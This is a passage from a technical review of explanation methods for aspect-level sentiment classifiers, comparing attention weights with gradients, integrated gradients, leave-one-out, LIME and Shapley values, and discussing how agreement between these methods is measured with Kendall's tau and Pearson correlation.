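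The contribution formula may explain why multiplying attention by its gradient removed most of the violations in the simple models. In a one-hop linear model, the gradient of score_c with respect to α_i is w_c · m_i, so multiplying it by α_i gives exactly the word's contribution. In deeper networks, the gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and removing a word is a large change. Liu and colleagues found that violations generally became more common on the two sentiment datasets as they added non-linear layers.

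They put the poor result for raw attention down to its lack of a sign, and tested this by splitting the gradient into its sign and its size. On Yelp reviews, the violation rates were:

- 31% for raw attention
- 16% for attention with only the sign of the gradient
- 15% for attention with only the size of the gradient
- 2% for attention with the full gradient

Adding the sign keeps the same top word and corrects its direction in many cases. Adding the size leaves every number positive but can change which word ranks first, and this helped just as much on Yelp. So the missing sign is about half of the problem there, and the other half is that attention often ranks the wrong word first. On news topics the size helped more, reducing the 28% for raw attention to 7%, while the sign reduced it to 18%.

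The test is limited because it checks only the top word. It also favors methods that use gradients of the output, because it measures changes in confidence. The sentiment datasets have five levels, from most negative to most positive, so a violation need not involve a word of the opposite sentiment. Removing "superb" could make a model more confident in the second-highest level because the word favors the highest. Liu and colleagues also accept that removing words can disturb a model in unintended ways, so they averaged over three ways of removing them.

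None of the six tasks is aspect-level sentiment, but one of the Yelp examples is close to it. The review praises "good service" and complains of "horrible garbage", and the model labels it negative. Raw attention weights can only be positive, so both phrases look like reasons for the label. An explanation without signs is most likely to mislead on reviews with opposing opinions, like this one.

### Hidden states that contain other words

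In the memory network, each contribution belongs to a single word. ATAE-LSTM sums hidden states instead. The formula still gives a contribution for each position, but part of the contribution from the exclamation mark after "dreadful" may come from "dreadful" itself. Tang and colleagues objected to this mixing in TDLSTM.

In the extreme case where every hidden state is the same vector h, the weighted sum is h whatever the weights are, because the weights sum to one. Each position's contribution is then proportional to its weight, but changing the weights would not change the sum. Even perfect agreement between weights and contributions would therefore not be evidence that the model had selected anything.

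The hidden states of LSTMs tend to point in somewhat similar directions. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar et al., 2020) measured this similarity with conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the states in the text. Conicity is 1 if all the states point the same way. Across 12 datasets for classification, question answering and other tasks, average conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77. It was 0.68 on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and 0.53 on Yelp, compared with 0.25 and 0.14 for vectors pointing in random directions.

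When Mohankumar and colleagues shuffled the attention weights, the outputs of these LSTMs changed little. This is stronger evidence than conicity alone, because hidden states that are similar overall could still differ in the few respects the classifier uses. When they trained LSTMs to produce less similar hidden states, shuffling had more effect. None of their models was aspect-level. ATAE-LSTM appends the same aspect vector to the input at every word, which might make its hidden states more similar, but this would need to be measured.

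Mixing may also explain why tokens that express no opinion often receive large attention weights. On Yelp, punctuation made up 11.0% of the tokens and received 28.6% of the attention. Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that a hidden state may summarize the whole context instead of representing its own word. If so, a heavily weighted period could contribute a lot of sentiment from elsewhere in the sentence. In BERT, however, Kobayashi and colleagues found that punctuation received large weights but contributed little, because its vectors were short. A heatmap of attention weights would look the same in both cases.

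Transformers also mix information across words. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) estimates that after BERT's first layer, a median of 30.6% of a position's vector comes from its own word. That word is still the largest single contributor in the first three layers, but in later layers another word sometimes contributes more. The paper therefore questions interpreting an attention weight as how much one word attends to another.

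### Paths around the attention weights

The contribution formula assumes that everything the classifier receives has passed through the weighted sum. In ATAE-LSTM, the last hidden state, h_N, bypasses this sum and could be enough on its own to decide the label. Tay and colleagues reported that h_N had a small effect on accuracy, but that does not show how much a trained model relies on it, because if the weighted sum and h_N are each sufficient, the model could use either.

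ATAE-LSTM also applies tanh before the classifier, so the words' contributions don't simply add up. Suppose two words each add 1 to the same number inside the tanh. One word alone gives tanh(1), or 0.76, and both together give tanh(2), or 0.96. Whichever word we count second seems to contribute only 0.20, although the two are interchangeable. Any method that assigns each word a share of the result therefore needs a rule for dividing it.

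The memory network has a bypass of its own, the transformed copy of the previous input that it adds at each hop. If L is the matrix that does the transforming, the classifier receives after five hops:

vec_5 + L vec_4 + L² vec_3 + L³ vec_2 + L⁴ vec_1 + L⁵ v_aspect

A heatmap of the fifth hop shows the weights behind vec_5 and omits the other five terms. The last term involves no attention weights and is the same for every review in which the aspect is "food", so it could encode a general expectation about food. In the restaurant categories that Wang and colleagues used, 74% of the training labels for food are positive, compared with 58% for service. A model that learned this difference could lean towards positive for food before taking any opinion word into account, and no heatmap would show it.

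In transformers the bypass is the residual connection, which adds each position's previous vector to the output of the attention layer. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) calculated how much of a position's new vector comes from other positions. The average per layer in BERT was 97.1% judged by attention weights alone and 85.2% judged by norms. It fell to 18.8% when they included the residual connection and the rescaling step that follows it. They analyzed BERT without further training on a task, and found similar trends on Wikipedia text and movie reviews.

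That seems to conflict with the estimate that only 30.6% of a vector comes from its own word after one layer. But the two papers measure different things by different methods, and Kobayashi and colleagues leave out the feed-forward network, which transforms each position separately in every layer. Even with their lower estimate of mixing, a lot could accumulate over 12 layers. If each layer kept 81% of what it received and these shares multiplied, about 8% of the original vector would remain after the last layer.

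## How other saliency methods define importance

Other saliency methods measure how a classifier's output responds when its input changes, so they work on almost any classifier, not just those that compute attention weights. Depending on the method, the change may be a tiny shift in a word's embedding, the removal of one word, or the removal of many words in different combinations.

Below, f(x) is the score a model gives to one polarity for the review x. In the one-hop memory network with a linear classifier, f(x) is the sum S of the contributions c_i = α_i s_i, where α_i is the attention weight of word i and s_i is its word score (w_c · m_i). In the worked example about the food, S was 0.04.

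### Gradients

The plain gradient measures how fast the score changes when the numbers in a word's embedding change slightly:

gradient_i = ∂f(x)/∂m_i

This gives a list of numbers for each word, one per embedding dimension, which we still have to reduce to a single score. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, describe three common ways to do this: take the mean of the list, the sum of its absolute values, or its length as a vector. The last two are never negative, so they lose the direction of the effect.

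If we hold the attention weights fixed, the gradient for word i is α_i w_c. Since w_c is the same for every word, the gradient's length is proportional to α_i and ranks the words exactly as attention does. Taking the mean of the gradient's components instead doesn't show whether a word supports or opposes the class, because "great" and "dreadful" get the same sign. Agreement between attention and gradients in this model follows from the algebra, so it isn't independent evidence that attention is faithful.

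In practice, changing an embedding also changes the attention weights. Differentiating the softmax adds a second term:

gradient_i = α_i [w_c + (s_i − S) ∂g_i/∂m_i]

Here g_i is the word's attention score before softmax. The new term depends on how far the word score is from the total. That difference is 1.96 for "great", −3.04 for "dreadful" and −0.04 for "the", so "dreadful" can rank above "great" if the attention scores change sharply with the embeddings. Lopardo and colleagues proved a formula of the same form for a one-layer classifier with several attention heads. Every term in it contains an attention weight, which partly explains why gradients and attention can correlate. They warn that this may not hold in deeper models.

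Gradient times input is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding:

m_i · ∂f(x)/∂m_i

With fixed attention, gradient × input equals α_i (w_c · m_i), the signed contribution. It estimates how much the score would drop if the word's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the score keeps changing at its current rate.

That assumption fails when the function flattens out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both gradient methods give the input no importance, even though it raised the output from 0 to 1. The tanh in ATAE-LSTM similarly flattens out for large values.

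### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to fix this. The method starts from a baseline x', an input that stands for the absence of information, and averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the real input:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x' + t(x − x'))/∂x_i dt

To score a word, we apply the formula to each number in its embedding and add the results. A program approximates the integral by computing the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line. In the flat example with a baseline of 0, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct change of 1.

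The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x'), a property known as completeness. If the computed sum is clearly off, the program used too few points.

Both the baseline and the path are free choices. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an embedding of zeros as the baseline, while *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) uses the padding token that fills short texts up to a common length. Any smooth path between the baseline and the input gives complete scores, but different paths divide the same total differently. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values.

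DeepLIFT, another method from 2017, also compares the input with a baseline, but it needs only one backward pass. It records how far each unit's activation differs from its value on the baseline and divides the difference in the output among the inputs in proportion to these changes, so its scores are also complete. Sundararajan and colleagues object that it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, because ratios of finite differences do not obey the chain rule.

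### Removing words

The leave-one-out score is the most direct measure:

LOO_i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

The free choice is how to remove the word. We can delete it, set its embedding to zero or put a mask token in its place. If we delete a word from the worked example and let softmax rescale the remaining weights, the new total is (S − c_i)/(1 − α_i), and the drop is

LOO_i = α_i (s_i − S)/(1 − α_i)

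S is the weighted average of the word scores, so deleting a word changes S only if the word's score differs from the average. If every word in a review had a score of 2, every contribution would be positive, but deleting any single word would leave S unchanged.

Leave-one-out also underestimates words that can stand in for each other. In the earlier example, where two words each add 1 inside a tanh, each word's leave-one-out score is only 0.20.

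Shapley values, which come from a 1953 method for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, deal with this by averaging over subsets of the words:

φ_i = Σ_T [|T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d!] × [v(T with i) − v(T)]

The sum runs over every set T of words that leaves out word i. Here d is the number of words in the review, |T| is the number in T, and v(T) is the model's score when only the words in T are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the words in T come before i in a random order. We therefore add the words to an empty review in random order, record how much the score changes when word i is added, and average over all orders. In the tanh example, each word adds 0.76 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so each gets 0.48.

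Calculating Shapley values exactly requires 128 subsets for seven words and more than a million for 20. Programs therefore usually approximate them, most often with a family of methods called SHAP.

LIME also removes many words at once, but it fits a simple model to the results:

1. Choose at random how many distinct words to remove and which ones, and replace them with a token for unknown words.
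2. Record the model's score for the altered text, and repeat with new random choices. Neely and colleagues used 1,000 altered versions of each text.
3. Give each version k a weight π_k that is larger the closer it is to the original.
4. Find the coefficients β that minimize Σ_k π_k (f(x_k) − β · z_k)² + λ‖β‖², where z_k lists which words are present (1) or absent (0).

Each word's coefficient is its importance. The last term, weighted by λ, keeps the coefficients small. Lopardo and colleagues proved that, for long texts and many samples, LIME's coefficient for a word in their one-layer model is approximately 1.5 times the difference between the word's contribution and what the replacement token would contribute in the same position. The approximation worked well on reviews of a few dozen words.

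LIME's regression gives the exact Shapley values if it drops the last term, uses a particular set of weights π_k, and covers all subsets. KernelSHAP is based on this result.

### The worked example continued

The table applies several of these methods to "Great food but the service was dreadful!" with "food" as the aspect. The first three score columns hold attention fixed. The gradient column assumes that w_c has length 1. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients would match gradient times input, so the table instead uses a baseline embedding whose word score is 0.5.

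| Word | Attention weight | Gradient length | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients, baseline 0.5 | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.32 | 0.32 | +0.640 | +0.480 | +0.92 |
| dreadful | 0.19 | 0.19 | −0.570 | −0.665 | −0.71 |
| but | 0.15 | 0.15 | +0.015 | −0.060 | +0.01 |
| ! | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.050 | −0.004 |
| service | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.045 | −0.090 | −0.05 |
| was | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | −0.040 | −0.003 |
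| the | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0 | −0.035 | −0.003 |

Attention and the gradient rank "but" above "service", while the other three columns rank "service" higher if we ignore signs. Integrated gradients with this baseline ranks "dreadful" above "great". Even the exclamation mark has a small leave-one-out score, because deleting it shifts its weight to the other words.

All of these columns are correct. A developer needs the contributions to see how the total of 0.04 came about, and the leave-one-out score to see what would happen without the word "great". The two rankings can differ without either method being broken.

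The tanh example shows the same thing with simpler numbers. Its two words are interchangeable, so each method gives them equal scores, but that score is 0.07 with gradient times input, 0.20 with leave-one-out, and 0.48 with Shapley values or integrated gradients.

Lopardo and colleagues show a similar difference between methods on a real review. All the methods they compared gave "questionable" a large score, but only LIME and gradient times input marked it as negative. The attention weights ranked "popular" first, unlike the other methods.

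### Choices that change a ranking

Papers don't always report the decisions a researcher makes after choosing a method, such as whether to rank words by signed or absolute scores. Under gradient times input, "dreadful" ranks last of the seven words when they are sorted from most positive to most negative, but second when they are sorted by absolute size. Absolute scores make more sense for a comparison with attention weights, because the weights are never negative.

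The baseline can change which word ranks first. In the worked example, "great" ranks first with a zero baseline, but "dreadful" does with any baseline whose word score is above about 0.14. Mask tokens raise the same problem, because a mask token may not be neutral about the food. Under Lopardo and colleagues' formula, LIME gives a word a score near zero whenever the word and its replacement token would contribute about equally.

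Transformers such as BERT split rarer words into pieces, so the researcher must combine the pieces' scores. Suppose a model splits "dreadful" into "dread", with a contribution of −0.80, and "ful", with +0.23. Adding them gives −0.57, which is smaller in size than the 0.64 for "great". Taking the larger piece gives −0.80 and ranks "dreadful" first, but adding preserves completeness. LIME may avoid the problem by removing whole words, but its units then differ from the model's.

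A word's importance also depends on which output the method explains. In the earlier softmax example, where the probability of positive was 0.67, suppose one word adds 0.5 to the neutral score and nothing to the others. Its leave-one-out score is zero if we explain the positive score. But removing the word raises the probability of positive to 0.74, so the word counts against the positive label if we explain the probability.

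With aspect-level models, researchers must decide whether to score the aspect words, a choice that doesn't arise in whole-text sentiment analysis. The memory network excludes the aspect from the words it attends to, so "food" has no row in the table. BERT can receive the aspect as part of its input, and a saliency method will then score "food" like any other word unless the researcher excludes it.

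With integrated gradients, the baseline can be an empty review that keeps the aspect, in which case the scores explain how the review moved the model away from its default prediction for that aspect (food, for example). If the baseline leaves out the aspect too, the aspect words can also get credit for that default prediction. For question answering, *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) similarly emptied the question but kept the image, table or passage fixed, so that only the question words received scores.

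### A taxonomy of the differences

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, classify methods by five choices:

- the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent
- the reference, which is the baseline for comparison
- the path from the reference to the input
- the perturbation distribution, which determines the altered inputs that count as nearby
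- the conservation rule, which determines what quantity a method passes back through the network

Leave-one-out and LIME scores depend mainly on how the methods alter the text. Integrated gradients scores depend mainly on the baseline and path, Shapley values on the value function, and DeepLIFT scores on the baseline and conservation rule. Sarpong and Commey show how the baseline matters with the function x₁ × x₂ at the point (1, 1). If the baseline is (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input 0.5. If the baseline is (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second 1, because only the second input differs from the baseline.

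They go a little too far in concluding that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. Disagreement can be a sign of interactions between words, as long as the methods use the same baseline and output. If a model only adds up its inputs, then leave-one-out, Shapley values and integrated gradients all agree when they use the same baseline. They disagree in the tanh example because the effects of the two words overlap, which is a property of the model.

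Their checklist for papers that report attributions is useful either way. Its first five items cover the output being explained, how features are grouped and signs are used, the baseline, how absent features are treated, and the path or sampling. It has no separate item for aspect words, which would fall under the definition of a feature.

### What the impossibility results prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores from any method that is both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients or SHAP, generally cannot predict how the model behaves on slightly different inputs. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

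A model with a single input shows why the problem arises. Suppose the output is 0 at a baseline input of 0, and 1 at the actual input of 1. Completeness then requires a score of 1. One such model's output could rise to 1.2 at an input of 0.8 and then fall back to 1. Another's could stay at 0 until the input reaches 0.8 and then climb to 1. Increasing the input slightly above 1 would lower the first model's output and raise the second's. Both still get the same score, because it measures the change in output from a distant baseline rather than the effect of small changes around the actual input.

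Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any saliency score and any local behavior, some model has both. Suppose a user has only the scores to tell two behaviors apart, such as an output that rises with a feature and one that falls. Whatever rule the user applies, the rate of correct answers guaranteed for the first behavior and the rate guaranteed for the second add up to at most 100%, the same total that tossing a coin achieves.

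The theorem has two main conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the example, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighborhood in question. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that behave as specified near the example and are made of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

There are exceptions. Most methods correctly recover the behavior of a linear model, and the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Querying the model many times also works. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten features of a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries would detect over 90% of cases where the output is sensitive to the features, with no false alarms.

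This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that the scores are usually misleading. To test the methods in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

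They did not test text, and the theorem applies to it only in part. They expect the proof to extend to features with more than a few distinct values. A position in a review can hold thousands of different words, so the scores may be a poor guide to what would happen if "great" became "decent". The theorem does not cover a word treated as either present or absent, because that feature has only two values. In that case, the leave-one-out score measures the effect of removing the word by querying the model directly.

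Later papers have misdescribed the theorem. Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. But integrated gradients has both properties, and the theorem limits what users can infer from that method's scores.

Caraker and colleagues prove a different result, which they checked with the proof software Lean. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking can reflect each model faithfully, stay the same after retraining and put every pair of features in order all at once. For two interchangeable features, retraining with another random seed reverses the order half the time. They propose averaging the scores over many trained models and reporting ties. The result concerns rankings of features across a whole dataset,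 and most of their evidence comes from tabular data. It would apply more naturally to a list of the words a sentiment model relies on most than to the explanation of one review.

Another option is to score words in groups. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that when the features in a group are correlated, scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions, while scores for groups can succeed. In a review, "not good" would get one score instead of separate scores for "not" and "good".

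## What agreement between saliency methods shows

Saliency methods compute different quantities, so some disagreement between them is unavoidable. Since 2019, researchers have measured how much the methods disagree on trained models, and several have treated poor agreement with other methods as evidence that attention is unfaithful. Most of them measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same words.

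### Kendall's tau on five words

To compute tau, we go through every pair of words and check whether both methods put the pair in the same order. If they agree on C pairs and disagree on D pairs, then for n words

tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

The table gives invented scores for "service was slow and dreadful".

| Word | Attention | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dreadful | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
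| slow | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| service | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| was | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| and | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Five words make ten pairs. Method A ranks the two opinion words as attention does but reverses the order of the other three, so three pairs disagree and tau is (7 − 3)/10, or 0.4. Method B only swaps "dreadful" and "slow", so one pair disagrees and tau is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. By this measure B is much closer to attention, even though it ranks a different word first and A only reorders words that barely matter.

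This problem is worse in longer texts. Suppose two methods rank the same two words first and second in a 19-word sentence and order the other 17 at random. Of the 171 pairs of words, 35 include a top word and are in the same order under both methods. The other 136 cancel out on average, so the expected tau is 35/171, or about 0.20. We can't tell from a low tau alone whether two methods disagree about "dreadful" or about "the".

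Tau also depends on how we treat signs. In the earlier example about the food, tau between attention and gradient times input is 0.67 if we rank words by the absolute size of their scores, and 0.19 if we rank them from most positive to most negative. (Tied pairs count as neither agreement nor disagreement here.)

### Attention against gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain predictions faithfully, they should correlate with other measures of word importance. They trained models for text classification, question answering and inference between sentences, each with one attention layer on top of a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions.

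For each test text, the attention weights were compared with the absolute value of gradient times input, computed with the attention weights held fixed, and with a leave-one-out score based on the predicted probabilities. A separate test replaced the attention weights themselves.

For comparison, they trained models with a simple averaging encoder instead of the LSTM. In these models, each word's vector depends only on that word's embedding, and attention still sets the weights of the average. The table gives the mean tau, with a range where it differed between classes.

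| Data | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Inference between sentences (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

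The algebra of the two encoders explains much of the gap. With the averaging encoder, the gradient score of word t is roughly α_t |w_c · h_t| times a factor that is the same for every word, where α_t is the attention weight, h_t the word's vector and w_c the class vector. Because the attention weight is a factor in the gradient score, tau is fairly high by construction, as it was for the one-hop memory network.

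With an LSTM, changing one word can change every hidden state. Leaving out the common factor, the gradient score becomes

g_t = |Σ_j α_j w_c · (∂h_j/∂m_t) m_t|

where m_t is the embedding of word t and the sum runs over all positions j. The word's own attention weight appears in only one term. If "dreadful" strongly affects the hidden state at the exclamation mark, and the exclamation mark gets most of the attention, "dreadful" will have a high gradient score and a low attention weight.

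Jain and Wallace also suspected that the cause was that hidden states mix information from different words. Their result is good evidence that attention over LSTM states is a poor measure of individual words' influence, but it doesn't show that the weights misrepresent how the model combined the hidden states.

Jain and Wallace (2019) acknowledged that unimportant words could be adding noise to tau, but doubted that noise explained the result. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average, on every dataset except SNLI. Attention's correlation with leave-one-out scores was also about 0.375 higher in the averaging models than in the LSTMs. Noise should have lowered these higher correlations too. This makes it unlikely that noise is the whole cause, but it leaves open how much of the disagreement is about words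 that matter.

Statistical significance is a poor measure of agreement here because it depends on text length. The average correlation with gradients was about the same for full film reviews and film-review sentences, but it was significant for at least 99% of the reviews and fewer than 60% of the sentences. The reviews average 179 tokens and the sentences 19, and even a weak correlation can be significant in a longer text.

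None of these models was aspect-level. If the pattern carries over, attention and gradients should agree fairly well in the deep memory network, which sums word embeddings, and less well in ATAE-LSTM, which sums hidden states.

### Agreement among the other methods

Low agreement between attention and other saliency methods would be stronger evidence against attention as an explanation if the other methods agreed with each other. Neely and colleagues (2021) tested whether they do, using LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, and two approximations of Shapley values called Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. They compared the five methods on the bidirectional LSTM that Jain and Wallace had used and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

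For DistilBERT, they used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers into one score per input token. They trained each model three times on each of five datasets and explained 500 test examples each time. Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, so they left those two pairs out of the averages.

| Mean tau | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
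| Among the five methods | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Attention with the five methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients with DeepLIFT, film-review sentences | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| All methods, inputs of one text | 0.42 | about 0.12 |
| All methods, inputs of two texts | 0.23 | about 0.14 |

Over both models, average agreement was 0.27 among the five methods and 0.17 between attention and the others. The other methods agreed with one another more than with attention in the LSTM, but less in DistilBERT. On the same film-review sentences, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT ranked words almost identically in the LSTM but almost independently in DistilBERT. Agreement between two methods therefore depends partly on the model.

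The LSTM results are also lower than Jain and Wallace's. On the film-review sentences, attention had a tau of 0.11 with integrated gradients, whereas Jain and Wallace reported about 0.40 with gradient times input. They ranked absolute scores and held attention fixed, and such choices may explain some of the difference.

The result for two-text inputs could apply to aspect-level models, because many of them, like Wagner and Foster's BERT classifier, take the aspect and the sentence as a pair, but this is a weak inference. The three two-text tasks involved judging whether one sentence follows from another or whether two questions are duplicates, and finding the opinion about a named aspect is arguably closer to ordinary sentiment analysis. Agreement also fell only for the LSTM, while the number of texts made little difference for DistilBERT.

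The follow-up paper *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) shows heatmaps from six methods for one film-review sentence. Nearly all of them highlight "technically", and they look alike at a glance, but the average tau is 0.01. In an example from an inference task, the average tau is 0.05 and the methods highlight different words. Very similar values of tau can therefore describe explanations that a reader would consider either much the same or incompatible.

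### Why agreement cannot grade a method

If we knew the correct ranking of the words, a method's tau with that ranking would measure its accuracy. Without it, tau measures only how similar two rankings are. Neely and colleagues point out that judging methods by agreement would imply that at most one of theirs is close to ideal for DistilBERT. They reject this way of judging methods rather than accept that conclusion. It makes little sense to count it against attention that it disagrees with other methods when those methods disagree just as much with each other.

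They also doubt that one ideal ranking exists. A ranking of words is a short summary of a long computation, and several summaries could be equally faithful. In the food example, the rankings differed and all of them were correct. Sarpong and Commey similarly write that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

High agreement is no safer as evidence of faithfulness, since two methods can agree simply because they share a calculation. In the LSTM, the tau between integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP was 0.97 on the film-review sentences. An error in how integrated gradients represents a missing word could easily affect both methods.

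Jain and Wallace said that gradients and leave-one-out scores were not ground truth, and that how strongly attention should correlate with them is subjective. Their data support a narrower conclusion that doesn't depend on a ground-truth ranking of words. A developer who wants to know what the model would predict without "dreadful" can remove the word and rerun the model. If attention correlates weakly with the results of such tests, an attention heatmap is a poor substitute for running them.

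The critics changed their advice on what to do instead between their two papers. In 2021 they recommended diagnostic tests of each method. In 2022 Neely and colleagues suggested trying several methods and having people check which explanations match human intuition for the use at hand, possibly alongside diagnostic tests. Checking against intuition may help in choosing a display for users, but it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

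### Pearson correlation and easy examples

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, defend agreement as one source of evidence among several, but think tau is the wrong way to measure it. They prefer Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves:

r = Σ_i (a_i − ā)(b_i − b̄) / √(Σ_i (a_i − ā)² · Σ_i (b_i − b̄)²)

Here a_i and b_i are the two methods' scores for word i, and ā and b̄ are their averages. Small differences between unimportant words hardly affect r. In the five-word example, r is 0.99 between attention and method A and 0.47 between attention and method B, which reverses the order that tau gave. Jukić and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which two methods both give "great" by far the largest score in a seven-word sentence but rank the other six words in opposite orders. Tau is −0.43 and r is 0.99.

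They compared the two measures on an LSTM and DistilBERT, using DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and the two SHAP variants. On film-review sentences, average agreement was 0.50 by tau and 0.65 by Pearson for the LSTM, and 0.15 and 0.28 for DistilBERT. These averages include the pairs of methods that share a calculation, so they are not directly comparable with the 2021 figures. Pearson gave higher values throughout, but DistilBERT's were still low. Neely and colleagues report in a footnote that they also tried Pearson and got similar results to tau.

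Pearson's higher values are not in themselves a reason to prefer it. It has the opposite weakness to tau, because one very large score can decide the result. If two methods both gave a very large score to a separator token in BERT's input, r would be close to 1 however much they disagreed about the opinion words. I would be cautious about relying on any single coefficient when a review contains two opposing opinions.

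Jukić and colleagues state the premise behind using agreement, which is that one trained model can have only one ranking of importance for a decision. If methods disagree, then at least one is unfaithful. The food example counts against this premise. Jukić and colleagues also concede that agreement works as evidence only if most methods are close to the truth, which they cannot verify.

Their experiments are more useful as evidence that agreement between saliency methods depends partly on how a model is trained. They retrained the LSTM and DistilBERT with a penalty that kept each hidden state close to the embedding of its word. On film-review sentences, Pearson agreement rose from 0.65 to 0.86 for the LSTM and from 0.28 to 0.60 for DistilBERT, and both models classified about as well as before. A second penalty, which made the hidden states less similar to each other, raised Pearson agreement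 on three of the four datasets for the LSTM and on two for DistilBERT.

This fits the idea that mixing information between words causes much of the disagreement, even among methods that don't use attention. But it doesn't show that the explanations became more faithful. Different methods can agree on a model that only adds up each word's contribution, so the penalty may have raised agreement by making the model simpler.

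Agreement also varied with how hard a text was for the model to classify. Jukić and colleagues called a text easy if the model classified it correctly in all five rounds of training, ambiguous if it did so in two or three, and hard if it never did. On film-review sentences, the average Pearson correlation between methods was 0.24 for easy texts, 0.36 for ambiguous ones and 0.30 for hard ones. Ambiguous texts also had the highest agreement on the other three datasets.

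They suggest that an easy text contains so much evidence for its label that small changes hardly affect the output, so gradient methods have little to measure. In the SemEval data, most sentences express the same sentiment towards every aspect, and many of these are probably easy in this sense. Agreement could therefore be different on sentences with opposing opinions, and an average over the whole test set would not show this.

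### Comparing only the top words

Most people who look at an explanation read only the few highest-ranked words. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use saliency methods, and 21 of them had run into disagreements between methods. The same number considered the set of top features the most critical information. Many also cared about these features' order and signs.

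All but one said that the raw scores of different methods are not directly comparable. This only partly counts against Pearson correlation, which stays the same if we multiply all of one method's scores by a positive constant. It does change if one method exaggerates large scores, while tau depends only on the order of the scores.

Krishna and colleagues based six measures on the interviews. The table gives each measure's value for the five-word example, with k = 2 and all scores treated as positive.

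| Measure | Definition | Attention and A | Attention and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top k words that both methods select | 1 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | share that both select at the same rank | 1 | 0 |
| Sign agreement | share that both select with the same sign | 1 | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | share that both select at the same rank with the same sign | 1 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the ranks | 0.6 | 0.9 |
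| Pairwise rank agreement | share of word pairs in the same order | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The first four measures use only the top k words, and the last two use all the words or a set that the user chooses. Without ties, tau equals twice the pairwise rank agreement minus 1, so the two differ only in scale. Sign agreement suits raw attention poorly because attention has no negative values. For the aspect "food", attention and gradient times input both select "great" and "dreadful" as the top two words, but their signs match only for "great".

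Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, not including attention, on an LSTM that classified news articles by topic. They looked at each method's top 11 words, a quarter of the average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but this measure is very strict because it counts only words that have the same position in both lists. If a second method puts one new word at the top and otherwise keeps the order, every other word moves down a place and rank agreement drops to 0, although the lists still share 10 of their 11 words. Feature agreement, which counts shared words regardless of position, reached 0.61 between the plain gradient and gradient times input, compared with about 0.25 for two random rankings.

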